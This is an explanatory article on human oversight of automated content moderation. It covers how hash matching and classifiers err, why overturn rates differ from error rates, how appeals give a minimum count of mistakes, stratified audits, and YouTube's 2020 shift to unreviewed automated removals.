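# Human oversight of automated content classifiers: notice, appeals and error measurement

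## How hash matching and classifiers make mistakes

Social networks, video sites, messaging apps and cloud storage services all forbid some content, either because the law does or because the company chooses to. Content moderation means finding that content and deciding what to do about it. No workforce could review every item on a large service, so software does most of the searching and much of the removing. TikTok removed about 112 million items in Europe in the second half of 2025, 93.8% of them without human review, according to company figures cited in *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

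Hash matching compares a digital fingerprint of each upload with a matching bank, a stored list of fingerprints from items already judged to break a rule. A classifier is a machine-learning model that scores how likely an item is to break a rule, even if nobody has seen the item before. Both produce false positives, meaning they flag or remove items that break no rule, and a user can lose a photograph, an account or an income as a result. Services therefore add human oversight. People check some of the results, users receive a notice of what happened and why, and users can appeal by asking the service to reconsider.

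In *Algorithmic content moderation* (2020), Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach complained that public debate treats matching and prediction alike as "AI", although they affect users differently. The two tools make different kinds of mistakes, so they need different amounts of human checking.

### Exact and approximate fingerprints

A hash function is a fixed procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string of digits, called its hash. The same file always yields the same hash. Exact matching uses cryptographic hash functions, which produce an entirely different hash if even one pixel of an image changes. This method almost never matches two different files, but anyone can easily evade it by cropping the picture or saving it again at lower quality.

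Perceptual hashing gives up some of that certainty to catch altered copies. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a technical paper from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, gives a simplified example. The software turns a picture grey, shrinks it, divides it into a five-by-five grid and averages the brightness within each square. It then writes 1 for each square that is brighter than the average of them all and 0 for each that is darker. The 25 digits in order are the hash, in this case 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011. Adding a small logo or changing the file format alters few of them. To compare two pictures, the software counts the positions at which their hashes differ and declares a match if the count is no higher than a set threshold.

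Working systems use longer hashes, such as PDQ, which Meta released in 2019. According to the documentation for an independent version on pkg.go.dev, the software shrinks the image, converts it to grey and smooths it to a 64 by 64 grid. It then expresses the grid as a sum of waves, keeps the 256 numbers that describe the broadest waves, and records whether each is above or below their median. Meta recommends treating two images as a match if at most 31 of the 256 digits differ. Two random hashes would differ in about 128.

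A higher threshold catches copies that have been edited more heavily, but it also catches more unrelated pictures, so setting it is partly a policy decision. Edited copies can be numerous. In March 2019 a gunman streamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, live on Facebook. Within hours the company had stored hashes of about 800 versions of the video. Gorwa and colleagues recount that in the first day users tried to upload it at least 1.5 million times and Facebook automatically blocked about 1.2 million attempts, so some 300,000 got past the block.

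### When a match is wrong

Two unrelated pictures can have the same or nearly the same hash, which is called a collision. Ofcom reproduces two unmanipulated photographs that look nothing alike but have the same hash under Apple's NeuralHash. *MONET* (2026) reports clusters of such errors from using a common 64-digit hash to remove duplicates from an image dataset. Pictures of a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug, each small against a plain background, had almost identical hashes because the hash keeps only the coarse layout. PDQ calculates a quality score alongside each hash, partly to warn of featureless images like these.

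Collisions are rare, but they still occur daily on very large services. *SoK* (2023), a review of moderation methods for encrypted messaging, gives about 3 in 100 million as the lowest known false-positive rate for a perceptual hash. At an assumed 4.5 billion harmless images a day on WhatsApp, that means about 135 wrong matches daily. A larger bank also increases the chance of a wrong match, because the software compares every upload with every entry. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) tested fingerprints for tracing where a picture came from, but the same arithmetic applies. It argues that a service with millions of entries needs a false-match rate of 1 in 10 million or lower per comparison. Even at that rate, a bank of one million entries would wrongly match nearly one upload in ten if the comparisons were independent.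 In practice they are not, and most of the false matches in the paper's benchmark came from near-copies in a product catalogue.

A wrong entry in the bank does more damage than a collision, because the software correctly matches and removes every copy of a legitimate item. This happened when Meta added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to its bank. If several services share a bank, the mistake spreads to all of them. Entries can be difficult to check later because keeping the original pictures is illegal for some categories.

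A whole bank can be audited, however. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which shares hashes of child sexual abuse material with US technology companies, commissioned an audit of one from Concentrix (2024), a supplier of content moderators. Over eight weeks, nine moderators gave each of 538,922 images and videos two separate reviews. They found 59 exceptions, or about one entry in 9,000. Fifty did not meet the legal definition, five were cartoons or anime, two would not play, and in two the moderators could not tell whether the person was a child or an adult. NCMEC removed all 59 within five business days. The error rate is very low, but each moderator averaged roughly 3,000 reviews per working day, which leaves only seconds for each review.

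People do not always agree on such material either. Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou (2026), in *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?*, had three Dutch police specialists judge 2,031 images and videos. A third reviewer revealed disagreement in 8% of cases, often over a person's age. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.893 when reviewers could see earlier votes and 0.670 when they could not, so part of the apparent consensus in some organisations may be deference to earlier reviewers.

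Even a correct match to a correct entry can lead to a bad removal, because a match shows that the picture is the same but not why someone posted it. The Trust & Safety Professional Association's *Common Automation Models* gives the example of footage that a terrorist group uses as propaganda and a human rights group uses to document war crimes. The association points out that effectively no context would make known child abuse images acceptable, which is one reason matching works so well for them. Matching works less well for any rule with exceptions for news, satire or condemnation.

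### From training labels to a removal

A classifier scores posts with a trained model instead of matching them against a bank of hashes. Usually, reviewers first label a large collection of past posts, for example as "abusive" or "not abusive". Software then adjusts the model until its outputs approximate those labels. The trained model gives each new post a score, and the service sets thresholds that turn scores into actions. It might remove anything above 0.95, send anything between 0.7 and 0.95 to a person, and leave the rest alone. Large services chain several models together. Long Fei, a former technical lead at YouTube, explained in The Markup's *How Automated Content Moderation Works (Even When It Doesn’t)* that some models detect signals such as guns or blood and others use those signals to determine whether a video shows gun violence.

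Newer systems can work without purpose-built training. A general multimodal model, which takes images as well as text, can use the written policy to classify a post. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports that giving such models detailed enforcement rules, rather than just the names and definitions of the prohibited categories, roughly halved the share of posts they flagged and brought their decisions closer to human judgement.

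Errors can occur at any of these stages. The labels may be wrong or reflect one team's reading of a vague rule. The new post may resemble nothing in the training data, or it may resemble the wrong things, as when Facebook's software mistook pictures of onions for naked bodies. The model classifies each item separately and can get any of them wrong.

A machine or a person may act at any of three stages: detection, when a classifier, a match or a user's report flags an item; decision, when the service settles what to do with it; and review, when that decision is re-examined, usually on appeal. Ofcom's *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023) describes a typical process in which moderators examine what classifiers and users have flagged, unless the service removes it automatically, in which case a person may never see it. A company can therefore truthfully advertise human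 review while software makes nearly all the first decisions. Human moderators may also lack the context to make an informed judgement. Joshua Sklar, a former Facebook moderator, told The Markup that he could see little besides the post itself: "You're pretty much viewing these things out of context."

### Why most flags can be wrong

Three measures describe a classifier's errors. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items it catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Precision, which matters most to people whose posts are removed, is the share of flagged items that break the rule.

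Suppose users upload 10 million items, of which 1,000 (1 in 10,000) break the rule and 9,999,000 are harmless. A classifier with 90% recall catches 900 of the rule-breaking items. If its false-positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags 9,999 harmless ones. Its precision is 900 divided by 10,899, or about 8%, so about eleven in twelve flags are wrong. The classifier is still right about 99.9% of all uploads, which makes overall accuracy a poor guide to how often its flags are correct.

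| False-positive rate | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | about 10,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 900 | about 1,000 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 900 | about 100 | 90% |

If *p* is the share of uploads that break the rule, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). For a rare violation, precision exceeds one half only when the false-positive rate is below roughly *rp*, here 0.009%, which is harder to achieve the rarer the violation is.

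Current models show the same effect. Majumdar and colleagues hand-labelled posts from the social network Bluesky and gave four of the stronger models the full policy. Among 1,000 random posts, of which 2.7% broke the rules, precision ranged from 31% for GPT-5.6 to 55% for Gemini 3.5. Among 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labelled as problematic, of which 83.7% broke the rules, all four models reached 87% or 88%. Gemini 3.5's precision was higher in the second set because so few of the posts were harmless. It wrongly flagged around two-thirds of those harmless posts, which were borderline cases that Bluesky had also flagged, compared with around 1.5% of the harmless posts in the random set (both rates are calculated from the published figures). These numbers are rough, because the random set held only about 27 rule-breaking posts and the researchers did the labelling themselves, but they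 show that a precision figure means little unless one knows the mix of content it comes from.

Services can miss fewer violations by accepting more false flags, or the reverse. Bluesky's existing system made no false flags in the random sample but caught only 12% of the violations. Shieldstral, a model built for safety screening, caught 96% but flagged a third of all the random posts, and its precision (the share of flags that were correct) was 7%. Better models reduce both kinds of error. In tests of a video moderation model described in *UNIVID* (2026), precision rose from 35.9% to 75.6%, which still leaves about one flag in four wrong.

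### Text, images, video, audio and live streams

The format of an item affects how much of the relevant evidence reaches the model. Judging text often requires evidence from outside the post. A reply may be abusive only because of the message it answers, and a slur can be an attack or a reclaimed word depending on who uses it. Majumdar and colleagues gave their models each post without its thread or the pages it linked to, and they name this as a limitation. With images, the model can also be misled by lookalikes, such as the onions. Images often include words on placards or in captions too, which the system has to extract and interpret together with the picture.

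Video takes a lot of computation to process, so systems usually work from a reduced version. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) compares three ways of giving a model a video: the caption and a speech transcript, the complete video file, or eight still frames with the caption and transcript. Only two of the four models in the study could take the complete file. In a three-minute video, eight evenly spaced frames are more than twenty seconds apart, so a brief violent act can easily fall between them.

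Transcripts similarly drop tone of voice, screams, gunshots and background noise, and they keep alarming words without the delivery that would have shown they were a joke. Ye and colleagues, most of whom work at TikTok, compared moderation from transcripts with moderation from the audio itself. They used a score that summarises precision and recall across all thresholds, where 1 is perfect. Using the audio directly raised the score for sexual content from 0.447 to 0.554. The gain for violence, from 0.559 to 0.580, was within the margin of error. A version of their model that transcribed speech more accurately was worse at moderation. The finished model's transcription error rate was 6.5% in English and 45.5% in Arabic.

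A moderator or classifier must judge a live stream while viewers are watching, based only on what has happened so far. If they interrupt it by mistake, the speaker cannot get the lost audience back. Hash matching is of little use against an original broadcast because the hash bank has nothing to match it to. A few hundred people saw the Christchurch attack on Facebook before the authorities reported it, and the company had nothing to add to a hash bank until then.

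### What people have to check

With matching, the number of human judgements grows with the size of the bank and hardly at all with the number of uploads. Nine people could check NCMEC's entire list twice in two months, and every service that uses the list benefits from their work each time an upload matches. After that, staff need to monitor matches for collisions and for entries that draw an unusual number of complaints. Deleting a bad entry prevents all its future errors, and the service can find and restore everything removed because of it.

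Nothing comparable exists for a classifier. Correcting one wrong decision doesn't correct the next one, so people have to check individual decisions. At 8% precision, they must do this before anything happens to the user. In the worked example, that means about 10,900 reviews for 10 million uploads, which is a lot but feasible. Google divides the work this way for child abuse images. Jasper (2022) writes in *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* that the company checks every hash before adding it to its bank, and that trained staff confirm each new image its AI flags before Google reports it.

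Classifiers also need continual sampling, because slang, news events and the rules change after training. In a random audit, people re-review a random sample of decisions to estimate precision. If true precision is about 90%, a sample of about 400 flagged items will usually give an estimate within three percentage points. Recall is much harder to measure. In the worked example, the classifier misses 100 items among nearly 10 million unflagged ones, so a reviewer would have to check about 100,000 random unflagged items to expect to find one miss. Services therefore have to look where misses are more likely, such as in user reports. Appeals also provide evidence of errors, but only in decisions that someone chose to contest.

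Hash matching differs less from classification when the match threshold is loose or nobody has verified the hash bank, because each match is then a doubtful judgement. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) therefore advises more human review where a service tunes perceptual matching for recall or uses unverified hashes, unless other technology verifies the content. It allows less review where confidence in the system is high and delay would prolong the harm to the person in the picture.

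If a classifier is precise enough, checking every decision before it takes effect may not be worthwhile, particularly for common offences such as spam, where false positives are less likely to outnumber correct flags. But even a low error rate produces many mistakes at high volume. According to TikTok's figures, as cited by Ye and colleagues, 97.6% of automated decisions were confirmed correct. If that rate applied to all of the roughly 105 million removals in Europe that no person reviewed, about 2.5 million of them were wrong. A random audit can estimate that total, but it identifies only the mistakes in its sample. To find most of the others, TikTok would need the affected users to report them.

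## Measuring a classifier's accuracy from its appeals

A service that accepts appeals already has counts of the items it removed, the removals users appealed, and the removals it then reversed. Dividing reversals by appeals gives the overturn rate. This rate can differ greatly from the classifier's error rate because the people who appeal are not a random sample of the people who lost a post.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

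Suppose a classifier removes 1,000,000 posts and 20,000 of those removals, or 2%, are wrong. One in five of the wronged users appeals, producing 4,000 appeals. Of the 980,000 users whose posts did break a rule, only one in a hundred appeals, adding 9,800 more. If the reviewers judge every appeal correctly, they reverse 4,000 of the 13,800 decisions, so the overturn rate is 29%, more than fourteen times the error rate.

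In symbols, let *w* be the share of removals that are wrong, *a* the share of wrongful removals that users appeal, and *c* the share of correct removals that users appeal. A perfect reviewer then overturns this share of appeals:

*aw* / (*aw* + *c*(1 − *w*))

The odds that an appealed removal is wrong equal the odds that any removal is wrong, multiplied by *a*/*c*. A service would need to know *a*/*c* to calculate its error rate from its overturn rate. It can't get that ratio from its appeal records, because they don't show which of the removals that nobody appealed were wrong. An overturn rate of 29% means an error rate of 2% if wronged users are twenty times as likely to appeal as other users, 7.5% if they are five times as likely, and 29% only if both groups are equally likely to appeal.

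Wronged users are probably more likely to appeal than others. TSPA's *User Appeals*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, says that people who appeal usually sincerely believe they broke no rule, and that deliberate offenders rarely appeal. The overturn rate will therefore usually overstate the error rate, but by an unknown amount that changes with the appeal process. If the service in the example switched to a one-click form, perhaps 40% of wronged users and 10% of the others would appeal. Reviewers would then reverse 8,000 of 106,000 decisions. The overturn rate would fall from 29% to 7.5%, even though the classifier's error rate had not changed and the service had corrected twice as many mistakes.

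The reversal share is the number of reversals divided by all removals, appealed or not. In the original example it is 0.4%, which underestimates the error rate because it leaves out the 16,000 wronged users who never appealed.

Real figures can be even further apart. According to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), sellers and other account owners in the EU appealed fewer than 0.07% of automated moderation actions on Google Shopping in the first half of 2025. Google reversed its decision in 71% of the appeals it closed, which amounted to fewer than 0.05% of all the automated actions. Because more than 99.9% of the actions were never appealed, both percentages are compatible with almost any error rate, and neither shows whether the system was mostly wrong or nearly perfect.

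### Reversals as a minimum

Appeals can still show the minimum number of mistakes a service made. If it reverses 4,000 removals because they were mistakes, it made at least 4,000, regardless of who appealed or why. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, who work at Meta, base a test on this minimum in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026). The paper is purely theoretical, and they have not yet tried the method on any company's records.

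The test needs an error budget, *b*, which is the largest share of wrong removals that the service has said in advance it will accept. A precision target of 97%, for example, is an error budget of 3%. Let *D* be the number of automated removals in a defined group, such as one month's removals under one rule in one country, and let *R* be the number of those that the service reverses on appeal. Some reversals may not be genuine corrections, so ε (epsilon) is the share to discount. The service has missed its target if

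(1 − ε)*R* / *D* > *b*

In the paper's example, a service with a 3% error budget removes 1,000,000 items and reverses 47,000 of the removals. If all the reversals are genuine corrections, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong and the service has missed its target. The budget allows 30,000 wrong removals, so the service has still missed its target unless ε, the share of reversals that were not genuine corrections, is at least 36.2% (17,000 of the 47,000). A reader therefore doesn't need to know ε exactly, only to judge whether the company is likely to be wrong about more than a third of the appeals it grants.

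Suppose instead that the reviewers in the earlier example, with its 13,800 appeals, reverse only 80% of the wrongful removals that users appeal and, by mistake, 5% of the correct ones. They then restore 3,200 posts rightly and 490 wrongly, so ε is 490 divided by 3,690, or 13%. The 800 wrongful removals that they fail to reverse lower the minimum, as silence from wronged users does, but the test remains valid.

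The service does not have to wait for every appeal to arrive. Its count of reversals can only grow, so once the count passes the budget of 30,000, later appeals cannot bring it back under. A service heading for 47,000 reversals would pass the budget when about 64% of them had come in, and one heading for 150,000 would pass it at 20%.

### What the test assumes

The service must count only reversals of removals in *D*, and it must count each removal only once. But companies often publish the reversals they made during a quarter, some of which concern removals from the previous quarter. A database of restored posts may also mix successful appeals with posts that engineers restored in bulk after withdrawing a faulty classifier. Agarwal and colleagues consider mismatched records the most likely explanation when a service appears to fail the test, and they advise checking for them before concluding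 that the classifier is at fault.

Google reports one such mistake in *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, a log of corrections to published data. A bug affected its count of reinstated videos for July to September 2023, and the company cut the figure from 31,183 to 26,483. About 15% of the reinstatements it first reported had been counted in error. An error of that size would not change the conclusion about the service in the 47,000-reversal example, but it would matter in a closer case.

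The test also assumes that the reviewer had the same evidence as the classifier and applied the same rule to the same standard. If a reviewer restores a video because the user explained in the appeal that it is a news report, the paper treats this as a new decision on new evidence. The same applies if the rule changed between the removal and the appeal. TSPA notes that services can judge appeals under the current policy to avoid training reviewers in old versions, so relaxing the rules can lead to many reversals even if the classifier made no errors. The method does not apply to a service that restores posts whenever it is in doubt but does not give users the same benefit of the doubt in its accuracy figures.

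This strict method measures only how often the service broke its own rules as they stood, on the evidence it had. A user whose war footage was removed because the software could not recognise journalism would probably call that an error, and would be right in the ordinary sense, but the method may not count it. If the rules are bad, or if the classifier and the reviewers misread them in the same way, the reviewers will uphold the removals and the method will not detect the problem.

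Finally, the service must set its target beforehand and independently of the appeals. Some companies might define accuracy as the share of decisions that nobody successfully appealed. The appeals could not show that figure to be wrong, because it is calculated from them, and the company could raise it by granting fewer appeals. The EU's transparency rules require platforms to publish indicators of accuracy but not to set a target, so outsiders currently have nothing to compare the reversals with.

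### Why passing proves nothing

A service may stay under its error budget on this test because its classifier is excellent, or because users don't know they can appeal, the appeal form is exhausting, or reviewers reject nearly everything. Rejecting more appeals lowers *R* and makes the service less likely to fail the test, without correcting any mistakes. The test also gives less protection to groups of users who appeal less often, because mistakes against them are less likely to be counted.

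If a service lets users appeal only 2% of its removals and its error budget is 3%, it cannot fail the test, because reversals will never exceed the budget even if every removal is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues want companies to identify such cases before looking at the data and report them as uninformative. Where a failure was possible but did not occur, they recommend the wording "no contradiction detected". The method therefore suits a regulator or internal auditor looking for problems better than a company seeking reassurance.

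### An example by content type

In this invented example, a service uses separate classifiers for text, images and video, each with an error budget of 2%, and every reversal corrects a real error.

| Content type | Removals | Appeals | Reversals | Share appealed | Overturn rate | Reversal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 8,000 | 2% | 40% | 0.8% |
| Images | 500,000 | 50,000 | 15,000 | 10% | 30% | 3% |
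| Video | 100,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 20% | 25% | 5% |

The classifier looks worst on text and best on video when judged by overturn rate, but this order is reversed when it is judged by reversal share, which is the share of removals appealed multiplied by the overturn rate. The order changes because people in this example are ten times as likely to appeal a video's removal as a text post's. That would not be surprising if a video takes days to make and earns its owner money, while a comment takes a few seconds to write.

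Images and video fail the test because at least 3% of image removals and at least 5% of video removals were wrong. Images would still fail if up to a third of their reversals were not genuine, and video would still fail if up to 60% were not. Text does not fail, since 0.8% is below the budget. A manager who saw only this table might spend the year's engineering money on video and images and leave text alone.

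The service then orders a random audit of 1,000 text removals, appealed or not. The auditors find 60 errors, or 6%, which implies about 60,000 wrongful text removals. Appeals corrected 8,000 of these, or roughly one in seven. Allowing for sampling error, the true number of wrongful removals is probably between 47,000 and 76,000, so text has also missed its target of at most 20,000 by a wide margin.

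These numbers also fit the selection formula. If 60,000 removals were wrong and users successfully appealed 8,000 of them, about 13% of wrongly removed posts were appealed. The other 12,000 appeals came from the 940,000 users whose posts did break a rule, or about 1.3% of them. Wronged users were about ten times as likely to appeal, which is why the overturn rate was 40% although the error rate was 6%.

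Images and video have error rates of at least 3% and 5%, but nobody knows how much higher the true rates are because neither has been audited. The text audit therefore does not show that text is the least accurate of the three.

### Errors nobody appeals

Schwemer's *Decision Quality and Errors in Content Moderation* (2024), as Agarwal and colleagues summarise it, points out that complaint counts understate errors because users don't appeal every wrongful decision. Schwemer suggests estimating the share that goes unappealed and adjusting for it. In the text example, the service would divide 8,000 by the proportion of wronged users who appeal. The result depends almost entirely on what proportion the service guesses, since 20% gives 40,000 errors and 10% gives 80,000. Agarwal and colleagues avoid guessing, but they can conclude only that there were at least 8,000 errors. A minimum is enough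 to show that a service missed a target, but a service deciding how many reviewers to hire needs an estimate of the total.

Another way to estimate the total number of mistaken removals would be to measure the overlap between the audit and the appeals, but Agarwal and colleagues reject this method for moderation because the two are not independent. Biologists use the same method to count fish. They tag some, release them, catch another batch and see how many already have tags. This works if being caught once does not make a fish more likely to be caught again. With removals, users are most likely to appeal the most blatant mistakes, and auditors are most likely to notice them, so the overlap would be too large and the estimate of hidden errors too low.

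A random audit needs no assumption about who appeals, but its accuracy depends on the auditors, who should not see what the classifier or the appeal reviewer decided. In Rottier and colleagues' study, police specialists agreed with one another much more when they could see earlier votes, and an auditor who similarly defers to the classifier will overstate its precision. The usual margin of error does not include auditors' mistakes. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs* state that the confidence intervals published for the company's own video sampling do not account for the quality of its raters.

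### Random and stratified audits

Suppose the service in the example wants a single audit of all 1.6 million removals. A simple random sample of 1,500 would contain about 940 text posts, 470 images and 94 videos, which is too few videos to measure the video classifier's accuracy precisely. A stratified audit divides the removals into groups, called strata, and samples each separately. The service might sample 500 removals of each content type.

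It must then weight the results by the size of each group. If the auditors found that 6% of text removals, 5% of image removals and 10% of video removals were wrong, there would be 60,000, 25,000 and 10,000 wrongful removals respectively, or 95,000 in total, which is 5.9% of all removals. Pooling the 1,500 judgements without weighting them would give 7%, because video accounts for a third of the sample but only a sixteenth of the removals. Appeals would have corrected 60% of the mistakes on images, 50% of those on video and 13% of those on text, so text users would have the most to gain from a regular audit.

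The choice of measure matters as much as the sampling method. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) argue that platforms should report precision and recall when the law asks for "accuracy". They connect each measure to a right. Low precision means the service is suppressing lawful speech, and low recall means it is leaving up discriminatory material from which people are entitled to protection. To show how ordinary accuracy can mislead, they ran a crude keyword filter on 1.7 million comments from news sites, 5.9% of which human annotators had labelled toxic. The filter was right about nearly 95% of the comments, but a filter that removed nothing would have been right about 94%. Only 58% of the comments the keyword filter removed were toxic (precision), and it found only 33% of the toxic ones (recall).

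Google publishes accuracy in this ordinary sense for Maps. For its 2025 EU report, people checked a random sample of users' contributions, such as reviews and photographs, and Google estimated that the automated system had made the right decision on 88% of them. The estimate by language ranged from 72% for Maltese to 94% for Norwegian and Greek. The sample covers all kinds of contributions, including those the system left alone, so the 88% figure can't be used to work out what share of removals were wrong. The margin of error is also wide, from 81% to 92% overall, about what a simple random sample of 130 items would give. But the sample does include contributions from people who never complained. Among Maps complaints in the same six months that led Google to either uphold or reverse its decision, it reversed 61%, which by itself would suggest a far less accurate system.

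### Estimating what a classifier misses

An audit of recall needs more labels when misses are rarer. As a rule of thumb, estimating a rare rate to within a fifth of its true value requires finding about 100 examples. Of the comments the keyword filter left up, 4.1% were toxic, so a simple random audit would need about 2,200 labels. If one item in 1,000 were a miss, it would need about 96,000.

Wei and colleagues reduce the work by stratifying. They train a second classifier to score the comments that the filter left up, then sort the comments by score into groups of equal size. People label a small pilot sample from each group. Most of the remaining labelling goes to the groups where toxic and harmless comments are most mixed, since a few labels are enough to establish that a group contains almost nothing toxic. The best version needed about half as many labels as simple random sampling to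 reach the same precision, which in the simulation would put the filter's recall between 28.9% and 37.9%. An inaccurate or even biased second classifier saves less labour but doesn't distort the result, because people still label the sampled comments and each group still has its proper weight.

User reports offer a cheaper check that works like the one for appeals. When someone reports a post that the classifier left up, and the service removes it under the same rule and on the same evidence, the service has confirmed a miss. Let *C* be the number of confirmed misses, δ (delta) the share of them to discount as not genuine, and *T* the number of correct removals. Then

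recall ≤ *T* / (*T* + (1 − δ)*C*)

*T* is unknown, but it cannot be larger than the total number of removals. In Agarwal and colleagues' example, a service makes 1,000,000 removals and confirms 140,000 misses. Even if every removal was correct and there were no other misses, recall is at most 1,000,000 divided by 1,140,000, or 87.7%. Subtracting the 47,000 removals that the service reversed on appeal lowers the ceiling to 87.2%. Both ceilings are below a target of 95%. Showing that the service missed this target doesn't require an audit, and any unreported misses could only lower the ceiling further.

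The ceiling on recall needs the largest plausible value of *T*, because the audit's best estimate of correct removals may be too low. If all 100 of a service's removals are correct and its only misses are the five it has confirmed, true recall is 100 out of 105, or 95.2%. But if sampling error leads the audit to estimate precision at 95%, the formula gives a ceiling of 95%, which is below the true recall.

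The more serious weakness is that the calculation must count removals by every method the service used to catch that kind of content. Suppose hash matching correctly removed another two million items and the company left them out. Including them would raise the ceiling to 3,000,000 divided by 3,140,000, or 95.5%, and the company might have met its target. Large services run many such systems at once, so someone would have to list them all before anyone could trust the result.

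### When reversals and an audit disagree

A company with both an audit and an appeal record can check whether reversals exceed the audit's upper limit on errors, but Agarwal and colleagues proved that this check does not work as it appears to. They say it was the first one they built. In the worked example, the audit of text removals put the number of errors at no more than about 76,000, so the check would raise an alarm if reversals exceeded that limit.

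If the service had reversed 90,000 text removals, all of them genuine mistakes, at least 90,000 removals would have been wrong and the audit's upper limit of 76,000 would be too low. A properly conducted audit of this kind sets its upper limit too low only about one time in forty, so a fault in the measurement is the likelier explanation. The sample may have been unrepresentative, the auditors may have been too lenient, or the 90,000 may have included reversals of other kinds of decision.

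Comparing reversals with the audit's upper limit reveals little about the classifier's quality, because the limit rises with the error rate. If the true error rate doubled from 6% to 12%, a sound audit would find about 120 errors in 1,000, and its upper limit would rise to about 14%. Reversals can never exceed the true number of errors, so they would still be below the limit and the alarm would not go off. Comparing reversals with a fixed target, such as an error budget of 2%, works because the target does not rise with the errors. The company can also compare the audit itself with the target.

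TikTok's figures show how easily such a comparison can mislead. Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report* gives 204,534,932 videos removed worldwide from July to September 2025 and 8,950,735 reinstated "after further review", which is 4.4%. Ye and colleagues cite TikTok's claim that 97.6% of its automated decisions were confirmed correct, which implies an error rate of 2.4%. The 4.4% figure is worldwide, includes removals by people, and may count reinstatements unrelated to appeals, while the 2.4% figure comes from TikTok's European reporting on automated decisions. The gap is a reason to ask TikTok for its records, but we can learn little from it about the classifiers until someone matches the two sets of decisions.

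### YouTube in spring 2020

YouTube provides an unusual chance to see what happens to appeals when a company suddenly relies more on software. Normally its classifiers flag videos and send most of them to human reviewers, who find millions each quarter that break no rule. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that when the pandemic kept many reviewers at home, the company let software remove videos that nobody had reviewed, rather than remove only what the remaining staff could check. It knew that some of these removals would be wrong, and it deliberately accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000 in a quarter, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

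The table uses numbers from YouTube's quarterly transparency report. For 2020, the removals come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* and Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020), and the appeals come from MyJoyOnline. The reinstatements come from The Verge's *YouTube took down more videos than ever last quarter* (2020) for the first quarter and TheWrap for the second. The last row comes from Google's *Transparency Report* and covers a quarter no later than early 2025. The percentages are calculated from these counts.

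| Quarter | Removals | Appeals | Reinstated | Share appealed | Overturn rate | Reversal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2020 | 6.1 million | 165,941 | about 41,000 | 2.7% | 25% | 0.7% |
| April–June 2020 | 11,401,696 | 325,439 | about 161,000 | 2.9% | 49% | 1.4% |
| Later quarter | 9,456,987 | 482,453 | 72,301 | 5.1% | 15% | 0.8% |

The firmest conclusion from appeals is a minimum number of mistakes. YouTube conceded about four times as many wrongful removals in the second quarter of 2020 as in the first, while total removals rose by a factor of 1.9, so the share of removals reversed doubled to 1.4%. YouTube had published no error budget, so it did not miss a target. If it had promised to keep wrongful removals below 1%, it would have exceeded that limit unless more than 29% of the reinstatements either were not genuine corrections or applied to removals from an earlier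 quarter.

The selection formula also supports a more speculative inference. Among appealed removals, the ratio of wrong to right rose from about 1:3 in the first quarter to about 1:1 in the second. If wronged users were more likely to appeal than other users by the same factor in both quarters, the odds that any given removal was wrong also tripled, whatever the initial error rate.

That condition may not have held. During this period, YouTube stopped issuing strikes for most videos removed without human review. It normally gives a channel a strike for breaking the rules after an initial warning, and terminates the channel after three strikes in 90 days. With fewer strikes to contest, people who had broken a rule had less reason to appeal, which would raise the overturn rate even if the classifiers were no less accurate. But users whose videos were wrongly removed also had less reason to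 appeal, and the share of removals that users appealed hardly changed. Child safety also overtook spam as the most common reason for removal, and people who post dares or challenges that a classifier mistakes for child endangerment may be more willing to appeal than spammers are.

The first quarter is also an imperfect baseline, because YouTube had already warned in March that creators might see more removals. In the last quarter of 2019, according to Tubefilter (2020), users appealed 109,000 of 5.9 million removals and YouTube reinstated 24,000 videos, an overturn rate of 22%. Google later revised that quarter's reinstatement count and stopped counting appeals against other penalties, such as age restrictions, so the comparison is approximate.

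The counts also record each removal and reinstatement in the quarter when it happened. Creators have 30 days to appeal, so some videos reinstated between April and June must have been removed before April. Because removals were rising so steeply, there were probably more unfinished appeals at the end of June than at the end of March. If so, 161,000 reinstatements is too low a count for the videos removed in the second quarter.

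The totals also cover more than one classifier's decisions. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reported that software first detected 95% of the videos removed in the second quarter, but the removals include spam, re-uploads that matched a stored fingerprint, and videos that a person confirmed after software flagged them. YouTube also chose to remove videos more broadly, so the additional errors reflect its decision about where to act without review at least as much as any weakness in its models. With the usual staff, the same models would have produced many of the same mistaken flags, but reviewers would have cleared them before the videos were removed.

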